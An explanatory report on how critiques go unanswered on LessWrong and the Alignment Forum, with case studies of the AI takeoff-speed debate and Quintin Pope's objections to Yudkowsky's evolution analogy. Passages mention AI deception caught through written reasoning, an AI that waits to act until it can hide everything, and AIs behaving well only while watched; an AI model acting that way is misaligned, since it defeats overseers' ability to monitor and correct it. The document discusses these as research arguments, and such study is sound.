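# Unanswered Critiques on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong

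## How criticism works on the two sites, and what counts as unanswered

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. Researchers publish much of this work outside journals, as posts on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Critics respond in comments or in posts of their own. There is no editor, so nobody can require an author to answer. Some objections get a careful reply within hours, but others get none, and a reader who comes upon the page years later finds a claim and a serious-looking objection with no reply. The conclusion that reader should draw depends partly on how the sites work and partly on what "unanswered" means.

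### Who can comment where

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about reasoning well. Anyone with an account can post and comment, although moderators review newcomers' first contributions and may reject them. According to LessWrong's FAQ, AI has been a subject there from the start, partly because Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

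The Alignment Forum opened in 2018. The LessWrong team built it and runs it on the same software and database as LessWrong. In 2021, only 50 to 100 members could post and comment directly, according to the forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* from that year. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments. The founders wrote in the forum's launch FAQ that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but they expected an online forum to offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review".

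Whatever a member writes on the Forum appears automatically on LessWrong. A LessWrong comment appears on the Forum only if a Forum member or an administrator promotes it. Outsiders can also submit to the Forum directly. Their submissions wait in a queue for up to three days, during which anyone can read and respond to them on LessWrong. The LessWrong copy of a thread is therefore the complete one, and an outsider's objection may never appear in the Forum copy.

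The same can happen to an author's answer. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, Peter Hase (2021) described co-writing a review of 70 papers on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside machine-learning models. Hase's co-author, a Forum member, posted the review there. Hase was not a member and could not respond to comments on the post, even though it carried Hase's name. The site team called this a bug, promised to fix it, and pointed out that Hase could have answered on the LessWrong copy. Someone reading only the Forum page would have seen no reply from Hase and could not have known that the software was responsible.

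### What readers and authors get to see

Every post and comment has a score, called karma, based on readers' votes. Votes from users with more karma count for more. LessWrong asks people to upvote what they want to see more of, and in 2022 it was trying out a separate agreement vote on comments. High karma on an objection therefore shows that readers were glad to see it, but not that they thought it was correct.

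For posts, karma competes with age. LessWrong's list of latest posts uses the ranking formula of Hacker News, a technology news site. In the form in which that formula usually circulates, a post with p points that is t hours old scores

(p − 1) / (t + 2)^1.8

A two-hour-old post with 5 points scores about 0.33 and ranks above a day-old post with 100 points, which scores about 0.28. LessWrong's constants may differ, but its ranking also favors new posts, and the site team has complained about this. The team wrote in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* that the algorithm "basically only shows you things that were posted recently" and gives people a strong incentive to keep discussing the latest content. Logged-in users now get some recommended older posts mixed in. The team conceded in *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka "Take the wheel, Shoggoth!")* that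 the old arrangement helped conversations get going, because everybody saw the same recent posts and commented on the same few. Most criticism probably also arrives while a post is new.

A bell icon at the top of the page notifies authors of private messages and of responses to their posts and comments. Authors can turn off the alerts for responses. Even with them on, a busy list is hard to keep up with. *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]* (2025) describes how the developer introducing the feed subscribed to a few users' comments and suddenly found the notifications drawer full.

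A reply post, a separate post written to criticise or answer an earlier one, is easier for an author to miss than a comment. It appears in the earlier post's pingbacks, a list at the foot of the post of other LessWrong posts that link to it, rather than among the comments. LessWrong explains "pingback" as "cited by". The notifications described in the FAQ cover comments, new posts and private messages but not pingbacks, so an author who relies on them may have to revisit an old post to discover a rebuttal.

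Authors can also moderate the comments on their personal blog posts once they have 50 karma, and on their front-page posts once they have 2,000. They can delete comments, remove a whole thread without leaving a mark on the page, and ban a user from commenting on anything they write. When the team announced these tools in 2018, in *[Meta] New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*, one of the first commenters demanded a public log of deletions and bans, and the site now keeps one. In the same discussion, a moderator argued that a banned critic can still write a top-level post, which is more likely to improve the record than a nested comment. A user replied that bans make the remaining criticism harder to find, and make it harder to tell that an author is ignoring critics. The moderator's point seems right about critics with the energy to write a whole post, but it applies less to someone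 who had only one good paragraph to contribute.

### The editor's part

Medical journals have a rule for this situation. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) says in *E. Correspondence* that authors have a responsibility to respond to substantial criticisms of their work, and that editors should ask them to. An editor's request doesn't guarantee a reply, let alone a good one, but it is addressed to the author by name, and an author who hopes to publish in the journal again has a reason to take it seriously.

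A journal's editor also decides how much criticism gets in. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined the policies of 330 leading journals, 15 in each of 22 disciplines. Only 207 accepted any form of criticism of their published papers. Where journals set limits, the medians were 1,000 words and 12 weeks from publication. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of up to 175 words, within three weeks. A critic on LessWrong can write at length, even five years after a post appears. The two sites let in far more criticism than journals do but have much weaker means of getting authors to answer it. Users disagree about whether authors are obliged to answer anyway.

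### Five things that can happen to an objection

A substantive objection is a comment or post that gives a reason which, if correct, would weaken a main claim of the original post. An objection can therefore be substantive and wrong. The definition excludes typo corrections, complaints about tone, a bare "I don't buy this", and sound points about side issues. Questions are harder to classify. Someone who asks "How did you choose the test cases?" may just be curious, or may be suggesting that the test cases were rigged.

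Suppose Mara posts an experiment in which she had a language model answer 200 questions, some honestly and some deceptively, and write out its reasoning each time. People who read the reasoning spotted 90% of the deceptive answers. Mara concludes that written reasoning will let humans catch deceptive AI systems. Tomas comments that Mara had instructed the model to deceive. He argues that a model that deceived without instructions might also produce innocent-looking reasoning, so the 90% is weak evidence about the case people worry about. He adds that 200 questions is a small sample.

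| Outcome | What happens next | Has Mara answered the main objection? |
|---|---|---|
| No response | Mara writes nothing about it, there or anywhere else. | No |
| Partial reply | Mara says she is now running 2,000 questions. She leaves the point about instructions alone. | No |
| Answer by someone else | Ines, another reader, describes an experiment in which a model deceived without instructions and its reasoning still gave it away. Mara stays out of it. | No, though Ines has |
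| Answer later or elsewhere | Mara is silent in the thread. Eight months on, her next post has a section about deception without instructions. It does not mention Tomas. | Yes |
| Full reply | Mara takes up the point about instructions in the thread. She argues that it fails, or she narrows her conclusion. | Yes |

An objection is unanswered if the author has not addressed its content in the thread, in a later post or anywhere else public. By this definition the first three rows are all unanswered, though that may seem harsh for the third. If Ines's experiment is sound, it removes much of the force of Tomas's objection, which is enough for a reader who cares only about the claim. But Mara has not said whether she accepts the experiment as a defence of her result or would rather weaken her conclusion. One sentence from her endorsing what Ines wrote would count as a full reply.

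A reply is full if it addresses the main objection, even if its argument is bad. If Mara responded directly to the point about instructions with a terrible argument, Tomas would still have received a full reply.

People can disagree about whether an answer is partial or full. If Mara honestly took the sample size to be Tomas's main complaint, she will think she answered him, while he will think she dodged. A third party has to reread the comment and judge which of the two points would do more damage to the conclusion if it were right. That is easy in this example but may be harder in a 2,000-word comment with eleven numbered points.

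A thread can also move between rows over time. This one could have no response in its first week, an answer from Ines in its third and an answer from Mara after eight months, so anyone who labels it should date the label.

Replies sometimes come late because someone overlooked a comment. Under the LessWrong FAQ, one user asked whether an old copyright notice was still valid, and another wanted to archive the site for private use. A member of the site team eventually answered both, expressing regret that the comment had "slipped my notice". These were questions rather than objections, but until the team replied, readers couldn't tell from the page whether it had missed them or chosen not to answer.

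### What to check before calling an objection unanswered

An author who has not replied under a comment may still have answered it in a later post, a public chat, a talk or a podcast interview, or in private. An objection answered only in private still counts as unanswered in the sense defined above, because other readers cannot see the answer, but it would be wrong to say that the author ignored it.

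The full LessWrong thread is the first place to look for an author's answer, since the Forum copy may lack comments that nobody promoted. The answer may also be missing from LessWrong's feed, which shows one line of replies at a time (a comment, one reply to it, one reply to that), so readers have to click to reach the other branches, as its developer explained in *LessWrong Feed [new, now in beta]*. The author may also have answered under a different comment, if several people raised the same point, or in a note added to the post itself.

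The next step is to check the author's later writings. The pingbacks at the foot of the post are quickest to check, but they only include posts that link back, so they would miss Mara's section on deception without instructions. Searching the author's user page is slower but more reliable, because it lists their posts and comments in one place. The search should also include papers, recorded talks and interviews from after the objection, especially for an author who now publishes elsewhere.

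The public moderation log may show that the author deleted part of the exchange or banned the critic, which would be a reason to doubt that the author simply missed the critique. If the author didn't reply on the Forum page, a reader can check whether the author was able to comment there directly, as Hase for a time was not. If all else fails, a reader can ask the author.

Finding one reply is enough for these checks to show that a critique was answered, but finding none doesn't show that it went unanswered, because someone may have replied in an unrecorded talk or an unarchived chat. The most a careful reader can report is that they found no public reply in the places they searched, as of a given date.

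When the search finds no reply, there are three common explanations. The author may have left the site or stopped reading comments there. The objection may have been made on an old post, where almost everyone, including the author, missed it. LessWrong's Annual Review, in which users reassess posts at least a year old, is one attempt to bring such posts back into view. Or the author may have read the objection and decided that a reply would take too much time. In all three cases, the original claim is still on the page, and the question remains how far readers continue to believe it, cite it and build on it.

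## A case followed for years: the critique of fast AI takeoff

Two critiques published on 23 and 24 February 2018 argued against the idea that AI will go suddenly from modest abilities to overwhelming power. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the idea's best-known supporters, thought both critiques were wrong, but Yudkowsky did not go through the arguments in public until November 2021. In the meantime, readers kept asking for a rebuttal, and some wrote down what they concluded from its absence.

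### Slow and fast takeoff

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, roughly defines takeoff as the process by which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The dispute is older than the book. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, which thousands of blog readers watched. Hanson expected AI to change the world gradually, as farming and industry had.

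Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. To double in four years, output has to grow by about 19% a year, since 1.19 multiplied by itself four times is about 2. In recent decades it has usually grown by 3 to 5%. Here are two imaginary worlds that both start with an output of 100:

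| Year | World with a slow takeoff | World with a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 119 | 104 |
| 2 | 141 | 108 |
| 3 | 168 | 112 |
| 4 | 200 | 117 |
| 5 | 400 | 234 |

In both worlds, output doubles during the fifth year. In the slow world it had already doubled over the previous four years, whereas in the fast world it had grown by only 17%. The four years must end before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise every fast takeoff would count as slow, because output at least doubles over any four years of growth that include a one-year doubling.

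Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one. He expected it to last a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. He also expected AI to transform the world sooner in a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would upend the economy before anyone built a superintelligence.

The answer affects what safety researchers should work on. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, pointed out in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that a gradual takeoff lets people correct AI systems as they go. In a sudden one, whoever built the system might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could react.

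### What the critiques argued

AI Impacts' critique of 23 February 2018, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, examined how often technological progress jumps. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. The group measured a jump by how many years of earlier progress it equalled. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, and knew of several other likely ones. It then went through the reasons people had given for expecting AGI to be an exception.

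One of these was self-improvement: an AI that is good at AI research could build a better AI, which could build a still better one, and so on. AI Impacts replied that such feedback loops are common and very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate the world, so someone would have to explain why this one would. The group knew of no such explanation but thought candidates probably existed, and it called the question open.

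Christiano published his essay the next day on his own blog and linked to it from LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. His basic argument is that somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, because worse versions are easier to build, and that it would affect the world almost as much as a better one. If both claims are right, the world will already have changed enormously by the time the most powerful systems arrive. Christiano thought this pattern had held up very well historically, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

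Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for fast takeoff. The two lineages separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft, so a modest change in a brain can apparently produce a huge change in ability. He answered that humans became good at technology more or less by accident, because evolution was not selecting for skill in science or engineering. An ability that nobody is optimizing can jump. AI companies, by contrast, will be trying to make their systems useful at every stage, so usefulness should rise more steadily. He also argued that before there is an AI that is great at self-improvement, there will be one that is mediocre at it.

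Both critics asked to be corrected. Christiano wrote that he did not feel he understood the fast-takeoff view and suspected that his list was missing its core arguments. In her companion post of 24 February, *Will AI see sudden progress?* (Grace, 2018), Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked readers to send in whatever was missing and offered to consider their essays as guest posts.

Several commenters under Christiano's LessWrong post said it had pushed them towards a gradual takeoff, mostly because of the point about chimpanzees. But another had expected a stronger case from Christiano, found this one unconvincing, and moved towards a fast takeoff. Christiano responded that people who already knew his views ought to move away from them about half the time when they heard his arguments.

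### A short reply and a long wait

MIRI responded briefly in 2018. Rob Bensinger, who worked on its communications, gathered remarks by Yudkowsky and by Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, and warned that this "isn't a proper response". Yudkowsky was grateful to Grace for raising the level of the debate. He did not see how the absence of selection for scientific ability explained how quickly our ancestors acquired it. He wrote that many steps needed more detail, which he hoped to write up soon.

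Soares thought "discontinuity" was a misleading word for the central disagreement. He did think that systems able to rewrite themselves would probably gain intelligence in leaps, but for him the main question was whether early progress in AGI would come from existing systems getting better or, as he expected, from new kinds of system that improved much more steeply. His example was AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, whose engineers had taken apart and rebuilt the design of its predecessor, AlphaGo, rather than just training it more. Grace replied on Facebook that she had usually meant the same thing by a discontinuity, one system doing much better than the one before. Her reply cleared up a misunderstanding but did not address the critics' main arguments, so it counts as a partial reply in this report.

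On 21 April 2019, fourteen months after the critiques, a LessWrong user called SoerenMind asked where the rebuttals were. SoerenMind had seen none that was by an established researcher, longer than a comment or otherwise convincing. The longer this lasted, SoerenMind wrote, the less weight they gave to "the outside view that proponents of fast takeoff may be right". The outside view here means giving a position some credence because well-informed people hold it, even if you can't follow their reasons. But SoerenMind also considered that nobody might have had the time or motivation to write a rebuttal, or that the subject might be too hard to explain.

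Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team, pointed to some earlier threads. Another commenter read them and found clarifications, disputes about terminology, and unsupported intuitions, but no real rebuttals. Raemon agreed that the threads were less relevant than they had seemed. The other commenter, whose position was much like SoerenMind's, basically believed the case for a gradual takeoff, was surprised to have seen no response in over a year, and now did most of their work on the premise that takeoff would be gradual. They had not fully accepted that conclusion because they knew many people still believed in a fast takeoff.

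So the commenter still gave the fast-takeoff view some weight while its proponents were silent, but no longer based their work on it. This was more because arguments were missing than because the silence was rude. The commenter had no model of their own that predicted a fast takeoff, and thought it a bad idea to build research on a premise they could not derive.

### Other people's answers, and MIRI's explanation

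Several people in the thread tried to fill the gap. Gloor (2019), in *Rebuttal of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds?*, offered a set of intuitions, including one that did not need a discontinuity at all. Suppose AI ability rises smoothly but very steeply around the human level. A project two months ahead of its rivals might then be far enough ahead to overpower them, even though nobody could find a jump in the graph. Gloor was not a committed proponent of fast takeoff, and asked readers not to move further against it if they found the sketch unconvincing. (The Center on Long-Term Risk lists this answer among its research but prints SoerenMind's question as the abstract, which makes Gloor look like the asker.)

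Søren Elverlin posted notes from a reading group that had discussed Christiano's essay when it came out. The group thought the essay conflated how long takeoff takes, how smooth it is, and whether it happens in one place. Elverlin also answered Christiano's request for a historical case in which a key insight had made a dramatic difference, proposing the multiplication of large matrices, which are grids of numbers. Elverlin said four insights had cut the time for one such task from a decade to a second. Christiano objected that the most famous of these insights, Strassen's algorithm, is slower than the textbook method for matrices of most reasonable sizes. This exchange between Christiano and someone outside MIRI examined the evidence in more detail than anything MIRI had published on the critiques by then.

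Another commenter had several counterarguments in mind and intended to write them up "someday". The commenter did not find the critiques very convincing, but had still shifted away from fast takeoff because of them.

Bensinger then replied for MIRI, whose researchers he called the most prominent proponents of fast takeoff. He wrote that they had not had time for a thorough response. They were trying to spend as little time as possible on anything but their core research, and their view of takeoff had many parts that would each need explaining. He described two of them. Soares suspected that the world might already have enough computing power for AGI and lack only the right ideas, in which case progress could be abrupt once someone had them. MIRI's researchers also thought it more likely than Christiano did that AGI would depend on new insights. Bensinger compared the two sides to people arguing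 about an atomic bomb before they understood nuclear physics. If one of them pictures better TNT and the other a small sun, they will disagree about how big the improvement will be.

He also warned readers not to infer, as SoerenMind had begun to, that the lack of a substantive response meant Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues now agreed with Christiano or thought the disagreement unimportant. He did not want others to stop working on the question until Yudkowsky found time for a blog post. This answer was useful because it ruled out one reading of the silence, but it gave readers only a rough idea of MIRI's counterarguments, so they still could not judge them. People disagree about whether an organisation owes its readers even this much.

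When someone later asked Bensinger for an update, he wrote: "No long-form reply yet, unfortunately!"

The critiques continued to gain support. In LessWrong's Annual Review of 2018 posts, Shah nominated Grace's post, which had moved him "quite strongly towards continuous takeoff (from a position of ignorance)". One user ranked Christiano's arguments among the most important conceptual progress in AI safety in recent years. On a personal wiki page, *Will there be significant changes to the world*, Issa (2020) called Christiano's position a reasonable default, but still did not understand MIRI's position well enough to say whether there was a strong argument against it.

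In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, criticized Christiano's argument about chimpanzees more formally. Writing it moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. Like the answers from Gloor and Elverlin, his criticism could help readers weigh the critiques, but it could not show what Yudkowsky would say.

### The answer, in a chat

Ngo also helped get Yudkowsky to reply. In September 2021, while the two were debating on Discord, Ngo asked for a response to Christiano's essay. On the afternoon of 14 September Yudkowsky wrote "maybe I'll try liveblogging some" and commented on it section by section for more than four and a half hours. Christiano then joined in, and they argued until after midnight. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), came out in November, three years and nine months after the essay.

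Yudkowsky mainly disputed the inference that a slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect. He accepted that every powerful technology has precursors but denied that the precursors need to have mattered much. He wrote that no company with 95% of Amazon's ideas had reached a tenth of its value, and that no cryptocurrency released a year before Bitcoin had handled a tenth as many transactions. A small difference in ability can also make a large difference to behavior. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before it acts.

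He replied to Christiano's claim that mediocre self-improvement would come before great self-improvement with an example from nuclear physics. In a chain reaction, the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. After 10,000 rounds, a reaction that started with 1,000 neutrons will have died out if the factor is 0.999, but will have grown to about 22 million neutrons if the factor is 1.001. A small, smooth change in the factor can therefore determine whether the reaction fizzles or explodes. This is a good reply to the view that a smooth cause must have a smooth effect, but it does not show that AI research has such a threshold, or that AI would cross it quickly.

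Yudkowsky argued that, in comparing humans with chimpanzees, it hardly matters what evolution was selecting for. Humans evolved from an ape through a fairly small number of genetic changes, so it must be *possible* for a small improvement to a mind to bring competence in a huge range of new fields. AI developers might stumble on such an improvement too. Christiano had given a reason why they might get there by smaller steps, but in Yudkowsky's view he had then treated smooth progress as the default without arguing for it.

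Yudkowsky also gave the historical examples Christiano had asked for, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo, and AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins). He conceded that the first general AI might well have a cruder design than a chimpanzee's brain, but did not think this implied a slow takeoff. Christiano had also suggested that developers could already build a very slow but fully general AI if they tried. Yudkowsky could not answer this argument because he had no idea what it had to do with the speed of takeoff.

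This was a full reply in the sense defined earlier, but it did not persuade Christiano. He answered that jumps happen where few people have been trying, and that computer Go improved suddenly when a large company took over from individual programmers. By the time AGI is close, he expected trillions of dollars to have gone into AI research, so rivals would already have taken the easy gains. He also argued that if some system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done it in a month and would have taken off first. Yudkowsky replied that decisive inventions often come from just outside a well-funded field, and that the money spent on ships and railways, for example, did not produce the first aeroplane.

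Much of the dispute depends on whether AGI comes from an approach that many companies are pursuing or from one that almost nobody else is funding. In the first case, Christiano's argument is strong, because dozens of competitors will have built something nearly as good. In the second, the slightly worse version he expects to come first may have existed only in the same laboratory, a few months earlier. Yudkowsky's examples show that such inventions happen, but he picked them because they fit his argument, so they don't show how often.

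### Looking for a bet

Neither man changed the other's mind much, though each came to understand better what the other expected. Christiano said his main update was that Yudkowsky did not expect AI products to suddenly earn fortunes, because Yudkowsky thought regulation and inertia would keep even very capable AI from changing the economy much before the end. This made the disagreement hard to test, since both expected fairly ordinary years until near the end. Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, and complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as surprises for the other side without predicting what would happen next.

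They did find two places where their expectations differed. One was economic growth. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI pushed world growth to 10% a year, that would look much more like Christiano's story than his own. The other was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal there by the end of 2025, while Christiano gave about a 1% chance that it would do so in 2024. Yudkowsky called this list a "pretty bare portfolio". A transcript records their continued discussion with Ajeya Cotra, another forecaster of AI progress. Christiano was never certain of a slow takeoff. He gave about a 30% chance of a fast one by his own test, and 10 to 20% for the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected.

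Yudkowsky explained his long silence by saying that he had already written longer essays against similar arguments by Hanson, and that they had not worked. If he answered this critique, he said, another would come in three months from an "infinite well" of them. He was tired, had lost a lot of hope and no longer had the energy for calm arguments. His doubt that a reply would do any good was a bleaker explanation than Bensinger's in 2019, which was that a reply would take too much time.

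Someone then linked the transcript in the 2019 thread, so anyone who finds SoerenMind's question can also find the answer.

### Where the question stood in 2025 and 2026

The olympiad forecast was the first to be resolved. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores on that year's problems. This counts in Yudkowsky's favor, because he had been much more inclined than Christiano to expect a sudden advance in this area. But it was a single forecast, and an AI can get much better at mathematics without taking off.

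Christiano's test was still unresolved, because world output had not doubled within four years, let alone within one. About eight years after the critiques, LessWrong users disagreed about whether this meant that takeoff had not begun. One thought it had begun in an unexpected form, with AI already speeding up programming and mathematics but still weak at other things. Another pointed out that Christiano had expected very powerful AI to arrive in a world already in upheaval, and that the world did not look like that yet. On this view, if takeoff had begun or was only a couple of years away, it was the kind Christiano would call fast.

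People were also still using the old arguments. In 2025 one writer argued on LessWrong that AGI would come from a new approach to AI, and that getting from that approach's first impressive results to superintelligence would take very little work. A critic cited the 2021 discussion and replied that a worse AGI of the new kind would come before a full one, the same argument Christiano made in 2018.

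SoerenMind had thought that the lack of a rebuttal made the proponents of fast takeoff less likely to be right. That could have been a reasonable inference in 2019, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that Yudkowsky had no answer. His point about evolution had already appeared briefly in remarks that Bensinger posted in 2018, and much of the rest of his later reply came from his debate with Hanson and an older paper. Some of it was new, since AlphaFold 2 did not exist when SoerenMind asked.

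It is harder to say how much the silence hurt his side. By 2019 at least one person was basing most of their research on the opposite premise, but Christiano's arguments might have persuaded them even if Yudkowsky had replied within a week. Only SoerenMind said outright that the long wait for an answer was itself a reason to change their mind. The subject was also unusually prominent, and the author had a colleague to speak for him and a friend to press him for a reply, neither of which most critics on LessWrong can count on.

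## Partial replies: criticism of the argument from evolution, and less famous cases

Yudkowsky took more than three years to answer Christiano's essay on takeoff, but he then went through all of it. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who criticized a different argument of Yudkowsky's, got a reply much sooner. The reply addressed only one of his more than a dozen points, and not the one he most wanted to discuss.

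### The argument from evolution

For millions of years, genes spread if they helped their carriers, and their carriers' relatives, to reproduce. Biologists call success at this inclusive genetic fitness. Natural selection favored nothing else in our ancestors, yet hardly anyone cares about it. People want things like sex and good food, which used to lead to surviving children, and they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without conceiving.

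AI developers also produce minds by optimizing for a score. In gradient descent, the standard training method, a program repeatedly measures the error in an AI's output and slightly adjusts the AI's internal numbers to reduce it. Yudkowsky infers that the AI's goals need not match what the score measures. It may pick up other goals that happened to go with good scores during training, and act on them once it is powerful enough for the difference to matter. This is item 16 in his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, where he stresses that such a mismatch happened in "the only case we know about", human evolution.

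People disagree about how much MIRI's case depends on the comparison with evolution. One LessWrong user thought the arguments about AIs acquiring the wrong goals would hold without it. Another replied with passages from a dozen texts and discussions involving Yudkowsky, Soares or Bensinger, and concluded that much of MIRI's case depended on analogies with evolution. If the second user is right, a good objection to the analogy would seriously weaken that case.

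### Why Pope thinks evolution is a poor model of training

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (Pope, 2023), Pope divides every learning system into three levels:

| Level | In humans | In AIs |
|---|---|---|
| What sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| What stores the results of learning | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
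| What applies them to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations, temporary numbers computed from each input |

Evolution works on the first level and gradient descent on the second. Children do not inherit their parents' skills or opinions through their genes and have to learn them. So evolution could hardly adjust anyone's values directly. It could only adjust the genome, which builds a brain that forms values from a lifetime's experience.

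Pope applies this to Yudkowsky's example of ice cream. Yudkowsky says evolution built us to want honey and gazelle meat, and ice cream later turned out to suit our taste buds better than anything our ancestors ate. Pope says this is not a case of a trained system going astray in a new environment, because nobody who likes ice cream today did their learning in the ancestral environment. Pope describes two sets of training runs. In one, brains were rewarded for eating gazelle. In the other, brains of much the same design were rewarded for eating ice cream, so it is no surprise that they like it.

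Predicting how an AI will behave after training requires examples of one trained system in new situations. Pope thinks two systems trained on different data will usually behave more differently from each other than one system does across two situations, so the analogy to evolution makes AIs look less predictable than they are.

He also points out that our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favor brains that valued it. He compares evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport when you can control only the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. An AI will presumably have some concept of human values while its developers are still training it, and they can use that concept in the training.

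This seems like the right diagnosis of the ice cream story, but much of the worry remains. Pope concludes from the story that developers should not reward AIs for bad actions, and he admits that this may be hard, because modern systems often learn from reward functions that their creators don't fully understand. Developers also can't withhold a reward for something they don't notice, and an AI that behaves well only because it is being watched gets the same rewards as one that would behave well anyway.

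### The reply Pope got

Pope first published the objection in August 2022, in a post that quoted and disputed item 16. Seven months later, he watched Yudkowsky on *Bankless*, a podcast for a general audience, and wrote his longer list of objections. By his count, the new post drew more than twenty times as many comments in a day as the old one had in seven months. Someone who seems to have been on the site team explained that people enjoy finding flaws in off-the-cuff remarks, and that a substantial share of long threads come from people irritating and misunderstanding one another.

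Yudkowsky's first comment began "This is kinda long." He asked Pope to name the strongest part, so that he could test whether it stood up to a response. He also wondered why anyone would criticize a simplified podcast rather than his more detailed writing, and later suggested that Pope pick an item from *A List of Lethalities*. Pope pointed out that he had done that the previous August.

Pope offered his section on self-improvement as his strongest point and said he was "pretty sure" Yudkowsky was wrong there. He was most interested in a response about evolution, but noted that this section was much longer and let Yudkowsky choose which to answer.

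Yudkowsky chose to answer the objection about self-improvement. On the podcast he had said that current AI does not get smarter as you run it, whereas people get smarter over their lives. Pope had objected that AI models do get smarter as developers train them. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had completely misunderstood him, and added, "And that's that, I guess." He said he had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, does not get smarter each time somebody uses it after training.

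Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him and thanked Yudkowsky for the clarification. He added the correction to his post and explained why he thought the corrected argument was wrong too. He argued that DeepMind could have programmed its Go player AlphaGo Zero to learn after every move instead of between games, and that researchers had already built systems that keep learning while they run, without these becoming far more capable than other systems. Pope concluded that existing AI was worse than humans at this kind of learning, but that enabling it would not unlock hidden abilities.

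So Yudkowsky replied fully to the point about self-improvement but only partially to the post. In fairness, Pope wrote the three-level explanation later, after other comments persuaded him to elaborate. The version Yudkowsky found too long already included the plane and the ice cream, but it was less clear.

### Was it fair to ask for one point?

One user called the response "enraging", pointing out that alignment researchers often complain that critics don't engage with their ideas, yet this critic had engaged and was told that his post was long. Another thought it unfair to tell people to read many long articles and then decline to read something a fraction of the length. A reader who had donated to MIRI and mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger of AI found the response so disappointing that they became slightly less worried about it.

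Others defended Yudkowsky, arguing that he had already debated Christiano, Ngo and Shah at length, that one more critic of the same general view was unlikely to change his mind, and that answering one point was better than answering none. One defender said that not answering every serious criticism was different from refusing to engage with serious critics at all. The same person saw a benefit in Yudkowsky asking publicly which point to answer. If he had chosen a point himself and shown that Pope had misread him, readers might have suspected him of choosing the weakest one. They could learn more from the result because Pope had chosen the point.

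I find this last argument partly persuasive. Sampling is a reasonable way for a busy person to decide whether to read on, and it counts against Pope that his most confident objection rested on a misreading. But he misread only one spoken sentence, and the objection about evolution doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky meant by it, so that objection could still be right. The misreading therefore gave other readers little reason to reject the rest of the critique, even though it gave Yudkowsky a reason to stop reading.

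Some people thought that not replying would have been better than this reply. One suggested that Pope was really addressing the podcast's audience, who could have discussed the post without Yudkowsky. Another user proposed that a prediction market should decide whether Yudkowsky read the post, and linked to one.

### Who did answer the objection about evolution

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this criticism in item 15 of the 2022 list, where he predicted that some readers would reject the comparison because gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck": the genome can carry only a little information into the brain, whereas training can adjust every weight. He replied that these readers give great weight to cases where no general intelligence appeared and too little to the one case where it did. This answers the objection that evolution is an unusual example, but not Pope's objection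 that the human case is an example of the wrong kind of thing.

The user Vaniver responded to Pope's whole post. According to another user, Yudkowsky called Vaniver's answers "pretty decent", which comes close to a full reply, but it is hard to tell which of Vaniver's many points he would have defended. The same user was correcting someone who had described Yudkowsky's engagement as "a couple tweets" that missed the points. They remembered a discussion of some length on Twitter between Yudkowsky and Pope's side, but did not look up the tweets.

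In the discussion under Pope's post, a defender of Yudkowsky argued that two kinds of training shaped humans, natural selection across lifetimes and learning within one, and that both can be instructive. The defender also restated Yudkowsky's worry with very little biology. A trainer can convey a goal to an AI only through examples, and many other goals may fit the same examples. I think this is the best answer to Pope, because the worry doesn't depend on evolution. It also concedes something, since evolution then illustrates the problem and is no longer the main evidence for it.

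Yudkowsky conceded a detail about ice cream in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site. He apparently accepted that it is not simply a stronger dose of what our ancestors craved. He thought the analogy survived and even became more meaningful, though harder to explain to a general audience. For instance, people prefer ice cream cold rather than melted, and nothing obvious about ancestral life would have let you predict that. This supports the claim that the results of optimization are hard to predict, but it has no bearing on whether evolution and gradient descent act on the same level.

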